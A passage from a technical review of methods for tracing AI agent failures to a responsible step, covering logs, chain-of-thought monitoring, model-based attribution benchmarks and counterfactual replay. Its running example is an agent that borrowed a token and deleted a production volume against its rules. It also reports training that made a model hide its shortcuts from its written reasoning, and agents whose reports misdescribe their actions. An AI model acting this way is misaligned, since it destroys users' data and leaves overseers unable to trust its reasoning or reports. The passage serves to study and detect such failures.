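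An investigator can find omissions and false entries by comparing the agent's log with one that the agent does not write. Zhao calls for checking each log against the other. An action found only in the outside log is missing from the agent's, and one found only in the agent's log may never have happened. The outside log has to come from a system that the action must pass through, such as a mail gateway, and it won't record actions that take another route.

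For PocketOS, Railway could provide such a log. Its record of API requests could confirm when the delete call arrived and which token it used, whatever the agent's log contained. It could not confirm step 2, because a decision has no effect outside the model until the agent acts on it. So the evidence is strongest for step 5, where the harm happened, and weaker for the step that the earliest-error rule selects.

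### The agent's written reasoning

Evidence for a decision such as step 2 comes mostly from the text the model wrote before acting, often called its chain of thought. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), one language model looked for cheating by another on coding tasks. It caught 95 per cent of one type of cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it saw only actions.

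In some cases the written reasoning also drives the action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with small agents managing log files, some of them locked. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning with text implying that a different file was locked, its next command tended to follow the replacement. In a harder version, the lock changed once before the decision. Without reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B moved the currently locked file in 17 cases and the unlocked one in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 cases and the unlocked one in 37.

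*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carried out the decisions they stated, but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. An explicit statement such as "I will delete the volume" is therefore better evidence of a decision than what an investigator infers from the agent's earlier reasoning. The measured rate of mismatch between statements and actions also varied about tenfold, depending on whether the researchers read the decision from an explicit tag or guessed it from phrases in the text.

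Written reasoning is much weaker evidence that something did not influence the model. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Training can widen this gap. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this was a small run that produced no released model. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. In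 a comparable run where the penalty was not applied to the reasoning, such words stayed about as common as before, which suggests that applying the penalty to the reasoning caused the drop.

Anyone who judged that model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on its written reasoning. This is a reason to keep training records as part of the system documentation.

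The record may not contain the full reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found reasoning entries in only 670. The median entry was 40 characters long, which suggests that the logs held summaries. Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts.

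### Explanations after the event

When a run ends, the agent usually writes a report for the user. In the same 5,851 sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these reports referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that read only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only broad types of action, such as reading or writing files. Summaries normally leave things out, but a greater concern for investigators is that the reports resembled the original plan more closely as the agent's actions moved further from it. The researchers could not determine how often reports contained false statements, because their automated check accepted many claims that a human reader rejected.

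*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out a further weakness of explanations requested afterwards, like the one Crane obtained. The model produces them in a separate computation, which may not use whatever drove the original decision and can instead build a plausible story from the text in the model's context.

A model's contrite tone does not show that it is accurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge authors' ages and then explain their judgements after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 contained some form of the word "stereotype". Yet in blind sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. The result may not apply directly to agents using tools, because the models were judging authorship.

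Parts of the PocketOS agent's explanation could still be useful, because a full log would let an investigator check them. They could compare the rules the agent listed with its instructions, and search the log for any check of the volume number. The agent's claim that it guessed only staging was at risk is harder to test. Unless it wrote that guess down before step 5, the claim is a hypothesis about its reasons.

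### The cost of keeping everything

Full records can take up a lot of space because the harness may resend the whole history to the model at every step. If each of T steps adds k tokens, saving every input in full takes about kT(T+1)/2 tokens. A run of 500 steps of 1,000 tokens each would take about 125 million tokens to save, although only 500,000 of them are distinct. It is better to store each piece once and record which pieces went into each call, along with anything the harness shortened or left out.

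Privacy is a harder problem. The inputs that help most with attribution may also contain passwords, customer records and private messages. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports while developers and deployers keep complete ones for investigators who ask. They recommend a default retention period, with longer storage for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases. They note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days would have been enough for PocketOS, where people noticed the damage at once, but not for an error that surfaces in a yearly audit. Anthropic and OpenAI also agree to store nothing by default for some approved customers, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

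Encryption offers a partial compromise. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of log entries and erases them after a set period, but keeps the decision about each tool call and fingerprints of the contents, so anyone can still verify the chain. An investigator can then prove that the system allowed a particular call but can't read the erased contents.

Reading a complete record also costs money. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long, and Wijk and colleagues estimated that they used about $400,000 of model access to analyse the material in six days.

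## Asking a language model to read the record

The easiest way to look for the responsible step is to give the record of a failed run to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. Nobody has to restore files or rerun anything, and the answer comes with a written explanation. How often the model identifies the right step depends on the length of the run, the model, and who decided which step was right.

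### Three ways to put the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared three procedures when they published Who&When in May 2025. In the all-at-once procedure, a model reads the task and the whole run in a single prompt, then names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step procedure, the model reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just happened, stopping at the first yes. In binary search, the model decides which half of the run contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left.

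A language model given the whole record at once can use the run's outcome to help work out whose mistake mattered. It then has to pick one step from a long text in which many steps look wrong.

The step-by-step reader examines each step closely but doesn't know what follows, so it can't tell a fatal mistake from one that the agent is about to correct. False alarms also add up. If the model wrongly flags a harmless step with probability f, the chance that it gets as far as step t is:

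(1 − f)^(t−1)

With f = 0.05, the model reaches step 5 about 81 per cent of the time but step 50 only 8 per cent, so it will usually stop too early in a long agent run.

Binary search needs at most eight choices for a run of 145 steps, but one wrong choice permanently discards the half that contains the answer. A model that chose correctly nine times out of ten would get all eight right in 43 per cent of runs. The choice is also harder when a mistake is in one half and its visible consequences are in the other.

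In the six-step PocketOS run, binary search would first compare steps 1–3 with steps 4–6. The later half contains both the borrowed token and the deletion, and if the model chose that half, the search could not return to step 2. A step-by-step reader at step 2 would see a plan to delete a volume in a staging environment. It might treat the plan as routine and first report an error at step 4. An all-at-once reader would also have the record of the data loss and could justify choosing any step from 2 to 5.

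The 184 failed runs in Who&When came from 127 agent systems. Captain-Agent produced 126 of the runs, and the hand-built Magentic-One produced the other 58. With the models of the time, reading the whole record at once was the most accurate way to identify the responsible agent, at 53.5 per cent, and reading it step by step was the most accurate way to identify the responsible step, at 14.2 per cent. Both figures are averages over several settings. The best step accuracy was about 25 per cent on the Captain-Agent runs, which average fewer than nine steps, and 8.77 per cent on the Magentic-One runs, which average 52 steps. The Magentic-One figure is roughly twice what random guessing would achieve.

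### Better models and more structured reading

Those scores are now out of date, and much of the improvement has come from newer models answering a plain question. In August 2026, *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave seven recent models failed runs without the correct answer to the task and asked them simply to name the critical step. Claude Opus 4.6 named the marked step in 46.8 per cent of the Captain-Agent runs and 27.6 per cent of the Magentic-One runs. Other researchers have built procedures that break the reading into smaller judgements. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, describes one of these. The table gives step accuracy on the two halves of Who&When.

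| Method | Captain-Agent runs | Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked directly | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 28.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked directly | 42.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | 46.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, asked directly | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| AgentRx, using Qwen3-235B | 41.3% | 25.9% |
| TRAJDEBUG, using Qwen3-235B | 48.4% | 22.4% |
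| FALAT, best result on each half | 46.0% | 29.1% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because a single run accounts for 1.7 percentage points in the Magentic-One half and the tests used different prompts. Scores for the same method can also vary widely. CHIEF, which builds a causal graph of the run, has a published score of 29.3 per cent on the Magentic-One runs. Rafi and colleagues reran it with three other models and got between 10.3 and 17.0 per cent, while Qi and colleagues got 19.0 per cent.

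**FALAT** tries to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that only passed it on. A model first writes a description of how the task should go, based on the task, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer. It isn't given the steps in between, so the agents' mistaken reasoning can't influence the description. The model then summarises the run in blocks at two levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.

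Next, it labels the connections between those steps. One step may build on another, repeat it, correct it, have no influence on it, or introduce a new error. Some steps are dead ends because nothing later uses their results. FALAT drops candidates whose effects cannot have reached the final answer, ranks the rest and keeps the top three. The model judges whether each step itself introduced the error and whether correcting that step would have produced the right answer. It picks the earliest step that passes, then compares it with the steps up to two positions away, arguing for and against each.

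In the PocketOS run, sending the delete call at step 5 builds on the decision to delete at step 2, so FALAT should trace responsibility back to step 2. Taking the token is harder to classify because it served the same plan but was also a new error.

FALAT's two best scores come from different underlying models: MiniMax 2.5 on the Captain-Agent runs and DeepSeek V3.2 on the others. Rafi and colleagues also tested the method with GPT-5.4-Mini, removing one component at a time. On the Captain-Agent runs, the search along dependencies, which gives the method its name, helped less than the layered summaries. Step accuracy fell from 42.0 to 31.7 per cent without the summaries and to 37.3 per cent without the labelled connections.

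**TRAJDEBUG** starts from the observation that failed runs contain many mistakes. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs and counted 381, or more than seven per run. Each run had one critical error. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, and another 22 went unrepaired but had no effect. A mistake found in a failed run is therefore probably not the critical one.

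For each step, TRAJDEBUG asks a model for two quotations from the record: what the agent wrongly committed itself to, and the instruction or earlier result that this contradicts. It discards any reported error that lacks either quotation. It then groups errors that violate the same thing and checks whether the agent later corrected them and whether they had a lasting consequence, meaning an irreversible change, an effect on the final result, or a repair that took more than half the run. A model picks the critical error from those with such a consequence. Applied to PocketOS, this method would group the decision to delete with the delete call, since both broke the rule against destructive actions, and would place that error at step 2.

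Across seven sets of failed runs, TRAJDEBUG averaged 34.1 per cent. The same model averaged 25.7 per cent when prompted directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the directly prompted models, averaged 31.3 per cent. But Qi and colleagues truncated long runs before giving them to the directly prompted models, while TRAJDEBUG worked from summaries of the whole run, so some of its advantage comes from input that covered more of the record.

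They also tested whether the diagnoses were useful by giving them to an agent that retried its failed tasks. The average success rate rose from 78.1 to 88.9 per cent. Feedback from a model asked directly about the critical step raised it to 87.3 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on the more elaborate method. Some of the gain may have come from retrying alone, because the comparison did not include agents that retried without feedback.

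**AgentRx**, a Microsoft method described by Barke and colleagues, looks for steps that break explicit constraints from the task or the tools' specifications. A model then selects the critical error. These rules are easy to audit, and the method did well on the Magentic-One runs, but in the same tests by Qi and colleagues it found the marked step in only 5.8 per cent of long coding runs from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. Many coding mistakes are misunderstandings that break no rule anyone could have written in advance. In the PocketOS run, a rule against unrequested deletions would most readily catch the call at step 5, because the decision at step 2 was not yet a tool call.

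**AgenTracer** replaces the large general model with a small specialised one. It uses reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters to find the responsible step, with training examples made by replaying failed runs with changes and by planting faults in runs. On Who&When, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 now does better on both halves of the benchmark without special training, but a small model is still attractive to someone who has to check thousands of runs.

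### Runs of 145 steps

Most Who&When runs are much shorter than the tasks companies now give agents. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. The agents were planning trips, fixing software, using websites and serving customers. Annotators marked the earliest decisive error that was never repaired, and a median of 48 more steps followed it.

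In one of the travel runs, an agent at step 73 recorded a nightly room price as the price for two nights. Later steps copied the figure into the itinerary, and an agent checking the budget corrected an unrelated sum for food and activities but left the lodging total unchanged. A reader who starts from the wrong total has to trace it back through all these steps to find its source.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods and their own, Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA), running all six on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ECHO, the strongest of the five existing methods, combines summaries at several levels with a vote among model "analysts".

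| Method | Responsible role | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 26.2% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| Step by step | 22.2% | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Binary search | 23.0% | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| ECHO | 27.5% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| FALAT | 19.0% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% | 37.4% |

Language models identified the exact step more accurately when they read the whole record at once than when they read it step by step, the reverse of the 2025 result. This is consistent with a step-by-step reader having more chances to raise a false alarm in longer runs, though the tasks and models also changed.

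RCTA summarises the run in segments, uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. For each step, it also looks for the latest earlier instruction from one agent to another that could have prompted the action. A model then decides whether the instruction already contained the error or the agent following it introduced the error. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues removed parts of RCTA one at a time, its score fell each time, but their 200 runs were too few to establish that any single part was necessary.

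Always naming the role most often at fault in each of the five sources would identify the responsible role correctly 40.3 per cent of the time. This baseline requires knowing those frequencies in advance, but not reading any runs. All five existing methods scored below it, and RCTA scored about 11 points above it.

Much of FALAT's low score of 2.8 per cent is due to the model used. On the 200-run sample, FALAT scored 2.5 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0 per cent with Kimi K3. When a method chains many judgements together, each mistake carries into the next stage, as Rafi and colleagues acknowledge, so a weak model lowers its accuracy more than it would for a method that asks a single question.

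On the same sample, the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol named the exact step in 17.0 per cent of runs when it read each run all at once, and in 30.0 per cent when it used RCTA. Kimi K3, also newer, did so in 11.0 and 31.5 per cent. Both models are months old, and stronger ones have since appeared. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested several of those, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but scored them by replaying the run with a correction and not against an answer key.

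### How reliable the answer keys are

All the scores above measure agreement with human annotators. A method that named a different but defensible step would get no credit, so the quality of the labels limits what the scores can show.

Each annotator spent 23 to 31 hours labelling Who&When and was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Ma and colleagues later doubted a larger share of the labels they reviewed.

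LongRCA Bench has better evidence on this, because several people independently annotated some of its runs. In 310 pairs of annotations, the two people named the same role 66.1 per cent of the time and the same step 40.3 per cent. In 38.1 per cent of pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart. Differences that large suggest that the annotators disagreed about what went wrong, and are unlikely to be counting errors.

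Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of how often one of them is right. Suppose each run has one correct answer, each annotator finds it with probability q, and two annotators who miss it never make the same mistake. They would then agree with probability q², so an agreement rate of 0.403 would put q at about 63 per cent. RCTA's score of 24.1 per cent is far below that, so poor labels cannot account for most of its errors.

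The published labels should be better than a single annotator's, because two experts resolved disagreements and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because they were still ambiguous. The ranking of methods also seems robust. Zhang, Feng and colleagues took the runs with several annotations and rescored them 10,000 times, choosing among the human labels at random, and RCTA came first every time.

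The annotation process could have favoured RCTA. The annotators navigated the long runs using summaries written by a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and RCTA relies on summaries from the same family of models, so both could easily have missed a step that those summaries left out. But RCTA also had the highest step accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and a Qwen model, so shared omissions can't fully explain its advantage.

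People agree much better on some kinds of task. Qi and colleagues had three annotators mark the critical step in failed runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Agreement was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for coding, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In customer service, a written policy usually states what the agent should have done. Coding tasks can be solved in many ways, so annotators have more room to disagree about where the run went wrong. The PocketOS run resembles both because the rules forbade destructive actions but nobody had written down how to handle a credential mismatch.

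### Planting the error

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by creating the error themselves. *Who&When Pro*, published in July 2026, describes a procedure that replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there, and lets the run continue until it fails. Nobody has to read the run to label the step where the error occurred. The procedure produced 12,326 failed runs based on 26 benchmarks, including tasks that involve more than text.

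The clear advantage of these labels is that nothing before the planted error made failure inevitable, since the agent had succeeded from exactly the same starting point. In a natural failure, an annotator has to judge whether the agent was already bound to fail before the error.

It is less certain that planted errors resemble natural ones. Zhang, Feng and colleagues report that the runs in *Who&When Pro* average 7.5 steps and that humans reviewed 100 of them. A short run with one planted fault is unlikely to contain the many repaired and harmless mistakes that Qi and colleagues found in natural failures. Much of the difficulty in finding the critical error is telling it apart from those mistakes.

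Natural errors also usually occur where the task is hard for the agent, and its earlier reasoning often leads up to them. The PocketOS agent had read a credential error and was looking for a way around it before it decided to delete anything. If a researcher inserted the same decision into a run that was going well, the text before it might give no sign of trouble. The abrupt change could make the error easier to spot, and a model trained on such runs might learn to look for abrupt changes. A planted error also may not reflect the agent's own tendencies. An agent that would never have chosen deletion by itself may well recover from the inserted decision.

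AgenTracer offers indirect evidence that planted and natural errors have something in common. Its training data included planted errors, and it still did well for its size on the natural failures in Who&When. But the data also included labels from replays of failed runs, so the planted errors may have contributed little. A direct test would be to train one model on planted errors and another on the same number of natural ones, then compare them on new natural failures.

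### Naming the last step without reading

A method can also score highly because the labelled step tends to fall in the same position in each run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested rules that ignore the content of a run, such as always naming its last step. That rule was right in 67, 88 and 96 per cent of failures in three sets of runs. Naagarajan and Streif generated these sets themselves, using customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, although Canale and Soulis cite the range as a finding about existing test collections.

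The way Naagarajan and Streif labelled the runs explains this. In some runs, the agent had changed the database in a way that made the correct result impossible, and they put the label on that change. In most, the agent had stopped too soon, for example by handing the customer to a human without making the booking. No action in such a run makes success impossible, so they put the label on the point where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end by definition. In a larger collection of 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step by replay in only 66.

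On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best position rule was right 44.2 per cent of the time, against 42.5 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing does so well because many of the runs have only a few steps.

The last-step rule also beat GPT-4o, which tended to choose an early step. In 32 of the longer runs, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the label 6 times. Naagarajan and Streif told a different model, Mistral-Small-24B, that when a task was abandoned, the labelled step was the one where the agent gave up. Its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 per cent on one set of runs and from 5 to 31 per cent on another. Much of what had looked like poor reading happened because the question hadn't made clear which step it meant.

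The rule is much weaker on other collections. On the Magentic-One half of Who&When, always naming the last step is right 12.1 per cent of the time, which is still better than the best result from Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 8.77 per cent. On the Captain-Agent half, always naming the second step is right 26.0 per cent of the time, slightly above their best result there. Their scores were therefore not yet evidence that reading the runs helped. On LongRCA Bench the last-step rule would rarely be right, because dozens of steps usually follow the labelled one.

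Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the score of the best position rule from a method's accuracy:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

For FALAT on the Captain-Agent runs, this gives 46.0 − 26.0 = 20 percentage points. Later methods therefore use some information from the content of the runs. Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published Who&When results with rules that always name the first, middle or last step, and six of the results were clearly better. AgenTracer clearly beat these rules on the Captain-Agent runs but not on the Magentic-One runs, where its lead was too small to rule out chance with only 58 cases.

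A language model can still fail to find the responsible step in a collection where guessing by position doesn't work. On 143 runs from the TRAIL benchmark, whose labels are spread along the runs, GPT-4o never named the exact step and came within two steps of it in 18 per cent. TRAIL's annotators had marked more than one error in 81 per cent of those runs, so the scored step was only one of several candidates. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

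### What an untested answer is worth

The step RCTA identifies is a useful place to start reading. It was within five steps of the labelled one in 37.4 per cent of the LongRCA runs. Reading only that step and the five on each side would cover about 8 per cent of a 145-step run, which saves a lot of work for a developer with hundreds of failures to look through. But RCTA's result is a poor basis for telling a company or a court that this step caused the harm, because it differs from the annotators' choice in three runs out of four.

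Models answer broader questions more reliably. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model decided whether a failed coding run was caused by the agent or by a defective task. It could run code and tests in an isolated copy of the environment. Its agreement with humans was 0.83 on the scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between human annotators. Weaker models blamed the task too often. A similar question about PocketOS would be whether the agent acted against its instructions, which is easier to settle than whether step 2 or step 4 was decisive.

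The model's written reason is weaker evidence for its choice than it seems. LongRCA Bench scores the role and the step but not the explanation, so a high score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Once a model has settled too quickly on a plausible step, its later reasoning may also justify that choice instead of challenging it, which Rafi and colleagues call anchoring. They added the comparison with neighbouring steps to counter this, but it can't correct a choice that is 40 steps away from the right one, only one that is close.

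Asking the model several times helps only partly, because copies of the same model may misread the record in the same way. ECHO, which takes a vote among analysts, was right in 13.2 per cent of the LongRCA runs.

An explanation is more useful when a person can check parts of it. For example, an investigator can find both of TRAJDEBUG's paired quotations in the record and see whether they contradict each other. If they do, the agent made a mistake at that step. The quotations can't show that the mistake caused the failure, and most mistakes in the runs that Qi and colleagues annotated did not cause the failure.

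FALAT uses a model to judge whether correcting a step would have changed the outcome, but the model only reads the record, and nobody reruns the agent. In some cases reading is enough. Anyone who knows how Railway's API worked can conclude that the PocketOS volume would have survived if the agent had not sent the delete call. It is much harder to say what would have happened if someone had corrected the agent at step 2, because that depends on how the agent tends to behave, and the record of a single run contains only one example of its behavior.

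## Restoring the run and changing one action

An investigator can get more examples of an agent's behaviour by rerunning it from the suspected step, t, which researchers call counterfactual replay. If the agent avoids the failure when the investigator changes its action at step t, but usually fails again when rerun without changes, that action made a difference.

### The four stages

1. **Restore.** The investigator returns the files, the databases and the agent's message history to their state just before step t.
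2. **Replace.** A different action runs in place of the original one, and its result goes into the agent's input.
3. **Continue.** The same model, with the same settings, carries on alone until the run ends. Chance affects its choices, so the investigator repeats this stage k times.
4. **Compare.** The investigator restores the same point again, runs the original action, and lets the agent continue another k times. These are placebo replays.

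An agent that failed once may succeed on a second try regardless of the change. Without placebo replays, an investigator would attribute those successes to the new action too.

Canale and Soulis call the difference between the two success rates "causal repair". Let Y_j(t, a) be 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds after action a at step t, and 0 if it fails. With a_t as the original action and a′ as the replacement:

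causal repair = (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Y_j(t, a_t)

The result runs from −100 to +100 percentage points. A negative value means that the replacement did worse than the original.

Suppose an investigator has a safe copy of the systems in the PocketOS run. At step 2, the agent decided to delete the volume. The investigator replaces that decision with a read-only request for the list of services that use the volume. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the data are lost in 9 of 10 placebo replays and in 1 of 10 replays with the new action. Success here means that the data survive:

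causal repair = 9/10 − 1/10 = +80 points

In one placebo replay, the agent makes the same decision at step 2 but decides differently at a later step, so the data survive. Without the placebo, the new action would have appeared to make a 90-point difference.

### How many continuations are enough

The table shows how uncertain such a result is. Its intervals combine the two rates' margins of error, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions. Five continuations cannot produce a rate of 90 per cent, so the table gives the two nearest results.

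| Continuations of each kind | Harm after original action | Harm after new action | Causal repair | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | +60 | 0 to +83 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | +100 | +39 to +100 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | +80 | +37 to +92 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | +80 | +64 to +88 |

Ten continuations would be enough to show that step 2 mattered, but probably not that it mattered more than step 4. Testing many steps also produces false alarms. In a run of 66 steps, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would flag about three even if no step made a difference.

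Small samples matter less in a benchmark, because errors on individual runs average out. Canale and Soulis used five continuations of each kind, and using only one would have changed a model's overall score by about 3 points. Someone investigating an incident has only one run to study, so errors can't average out across runs.

### ReplayRCA

ReplayRCA (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) tests how well language models diagnose failures. A model reads a failed run, then names one step and one replacement tool call. ReplayRCA scores the model by the causal repair this correction achieves.

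The failures come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock. To restore a run, a program reruns the recorded actions from the beginning and checks that every result matches the recording exactly. The diagnosing model can't send the agent advice, because the program discards or shortens any free text in the replacement call.

Canale and Soulis kept only repeatable failures, in which the agent failed a task in at least two of three attempts and then succeeded in at most one of five placebo replays. This left 62 failures with an average length of 66 steps.

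The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of +51.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from +40 to +63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3, but reached +47.4 when it could reason for longer. No difference between two models remained statistically significant after correction for the 78 pairwise comparisons, so the order of the models means little. There is better evidence that some failures are hard to repair with one action, since five of the 62 were not repaired by any model.

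Always naming the last step, which scored well on some labelled collections, does poorly here. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step, its causal repair fell from +45.2 to +28.1 points. When models chose the last step themselves, 90 per cent of the continuations succeeded, because such runs typically lacked only one action at the end.

In one run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent's email to the customer was missing required content. The 13 models proposed corrections at three different steps:

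- Nine models replaced the email at step 43. For seven of them, all five continuations succeeded, against one of five placebo replays, a causal repair of +80.
- Three models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order. Two of them chose the same order and scored +60, while the third chose a different order and scored +20.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42. All five continuations failed, although three of five placebo replays from that step succeeded, so it scored −60.

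The unchanged run did better from step 42 than from step 43, probably because the agent got another chance to write the email.

A diagnosis can also change when the model is asked again. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna twice about the same failures, it chose the same step 74 per cent of the time, and its scores on individual failures differed by 21 points on average. An investigator would do better to collect several diagnoses and replay each one.

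### Other ways to restore and change a run

Several other methods restore a run and continue it. Shah developed Causal Agent Replay, and Ma and colleagues developed DoVer. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, and *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) summarises REFLECT. The table compares these methods and *CausalFlow* with ReplayRCA.

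| Method | How it restores the run | What it changes | What it counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayRCA | Executes the recorded actions again in a simulation | One tool call | Success rate minus placebo rate |
| Causal Agent Replay | Keeps the earlier actions fixed | Usually nothing, as the model decides again | Change in how often the bad outcome occurs |
| DoVer | Loads a checkpoint saved during the run | The lead agent's plan or an instruction | Success in at least two of three continuations |
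| REFLECT | Resumes from the recorded conversation | Adds a repair message | Comparison with placebo and wrong-step reruns |
| *CausalFlow* | Keeps the earlier steps and recomputes the later ones | One step, in three corrected versions | Success with any version |
| SymTrace | Restarts the system and supplies recorded replies | Adds a repair instruction | Success after the change |

**Causal Agent Replay** does not need a replacement action, because the same model makes the decision at step t again, but it also makes every later decision again. Rerunning the PocketOS agent from step 1 might save the data because the agent decides differently at step 2, and step 1, reading the error message, would then look like a cause. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still has a measurable effect.

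Which step the method selects can depend on how many continuations are run. If deciding again at step 4 saves the data 30 per cent of the time, ten continuations may be too few to rule out an effect of zero, and the method would then select an earlier step. Shah confirmed that the method finds the right step in small artificial models where the answer is known, but its accuracy on real agents' failures remains unknown.

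**DoVer** changes what the lead agent tells the others. The continued runs succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time on tasks from the Magentic-One half of Who&When, and 27.5 per cent of the time on a set of easier tasks. Around 60 per cent of the diagnoses on the Who&When tasks remained inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the lead agent told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent could only scroll one page at a time. A failed repair doesn't show that the diagnosis was wrong. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases.

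**CausalFlow** reruns the later steps only where a program can execute them. For two web-research benchmarks, a language model instead predicted whether the changed run would succeed. People checked 30 of these repairs on each benchmark and confirmed about 91 per cent on one and 86 per cent on the other. CausalFlow also accepts any success among three versions, which is lenient. If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of recovering regardless of the change, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49 per cent of the time.

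**SymTrace** restarts the whole agent system, so it needs no saved checkpoint. For each model or tool call before the chosen step, it returns the recorded reply. If a call differs from the recorded one, the replay stops. From the chosen step onward, all calls go to the live model and live tools.

### Runs that succeed without a repair

Luan and colleagues measured how often agents recover by chance, using 536 failed runs, mostly of web tasks. They restarted each task up to three times without guidance, and 6.90 per cent succeeded at least once. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of those failed at least once. So when a run succeeds or fails after an action is changed, the change may not be the cause.

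One of the chance successes was only a guess. The task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the agents never found the weather records. In one rerun they answered 30 per cent, and the benchmark accepted it, although they had said they were relying on general patterns.

Repairs aimed at a suspicious step rescued 20.15 per cent of the failed runs in one attempt, while repairs at a random step rescued 3.73 per cent. Luan and colleagues did not test the choice of step separately from the guidance that came with it, so either could explain the difference.

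The rate of chance recovery varies greatly between systems. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed failed runs from seven combinations of agent system and benchmark. When they changed nothing, between 1.0 and 42.1 per cent of the runs succeeded, depending on the combination. The highest rate came from a system solving GSMPlus maths problems. Correcting an error in those runs raised the rate only to 49.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

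Ma and colleagues reported a 49.0 per cent success rate for DoVer on GSMPlus, using the same agent framework but no placebo replays. The studies differed in other ways, so one can't simply subtract one figure from the other, but many of DoVer's successes on that benchmark might have occurred without any correction.

*VERSE* (2026) describes a method for improving agent software in which a repair is accepted only if a second replay also succeeds. This filter is useful, but an agent that recovers by chance 42 per cent of the time would still pass both replays 18 per cent of the time. Placebo replays directly measure how often the agent recovers by chance.

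### Does the restored run behave like the original?

A placebo replay shows what happens from the restored point, but it is evidence about the original run only if that point matches the original one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure this match by comparing an unchanged restored run with a reference run that was not restored, and to publish the result as a "replay certificate."

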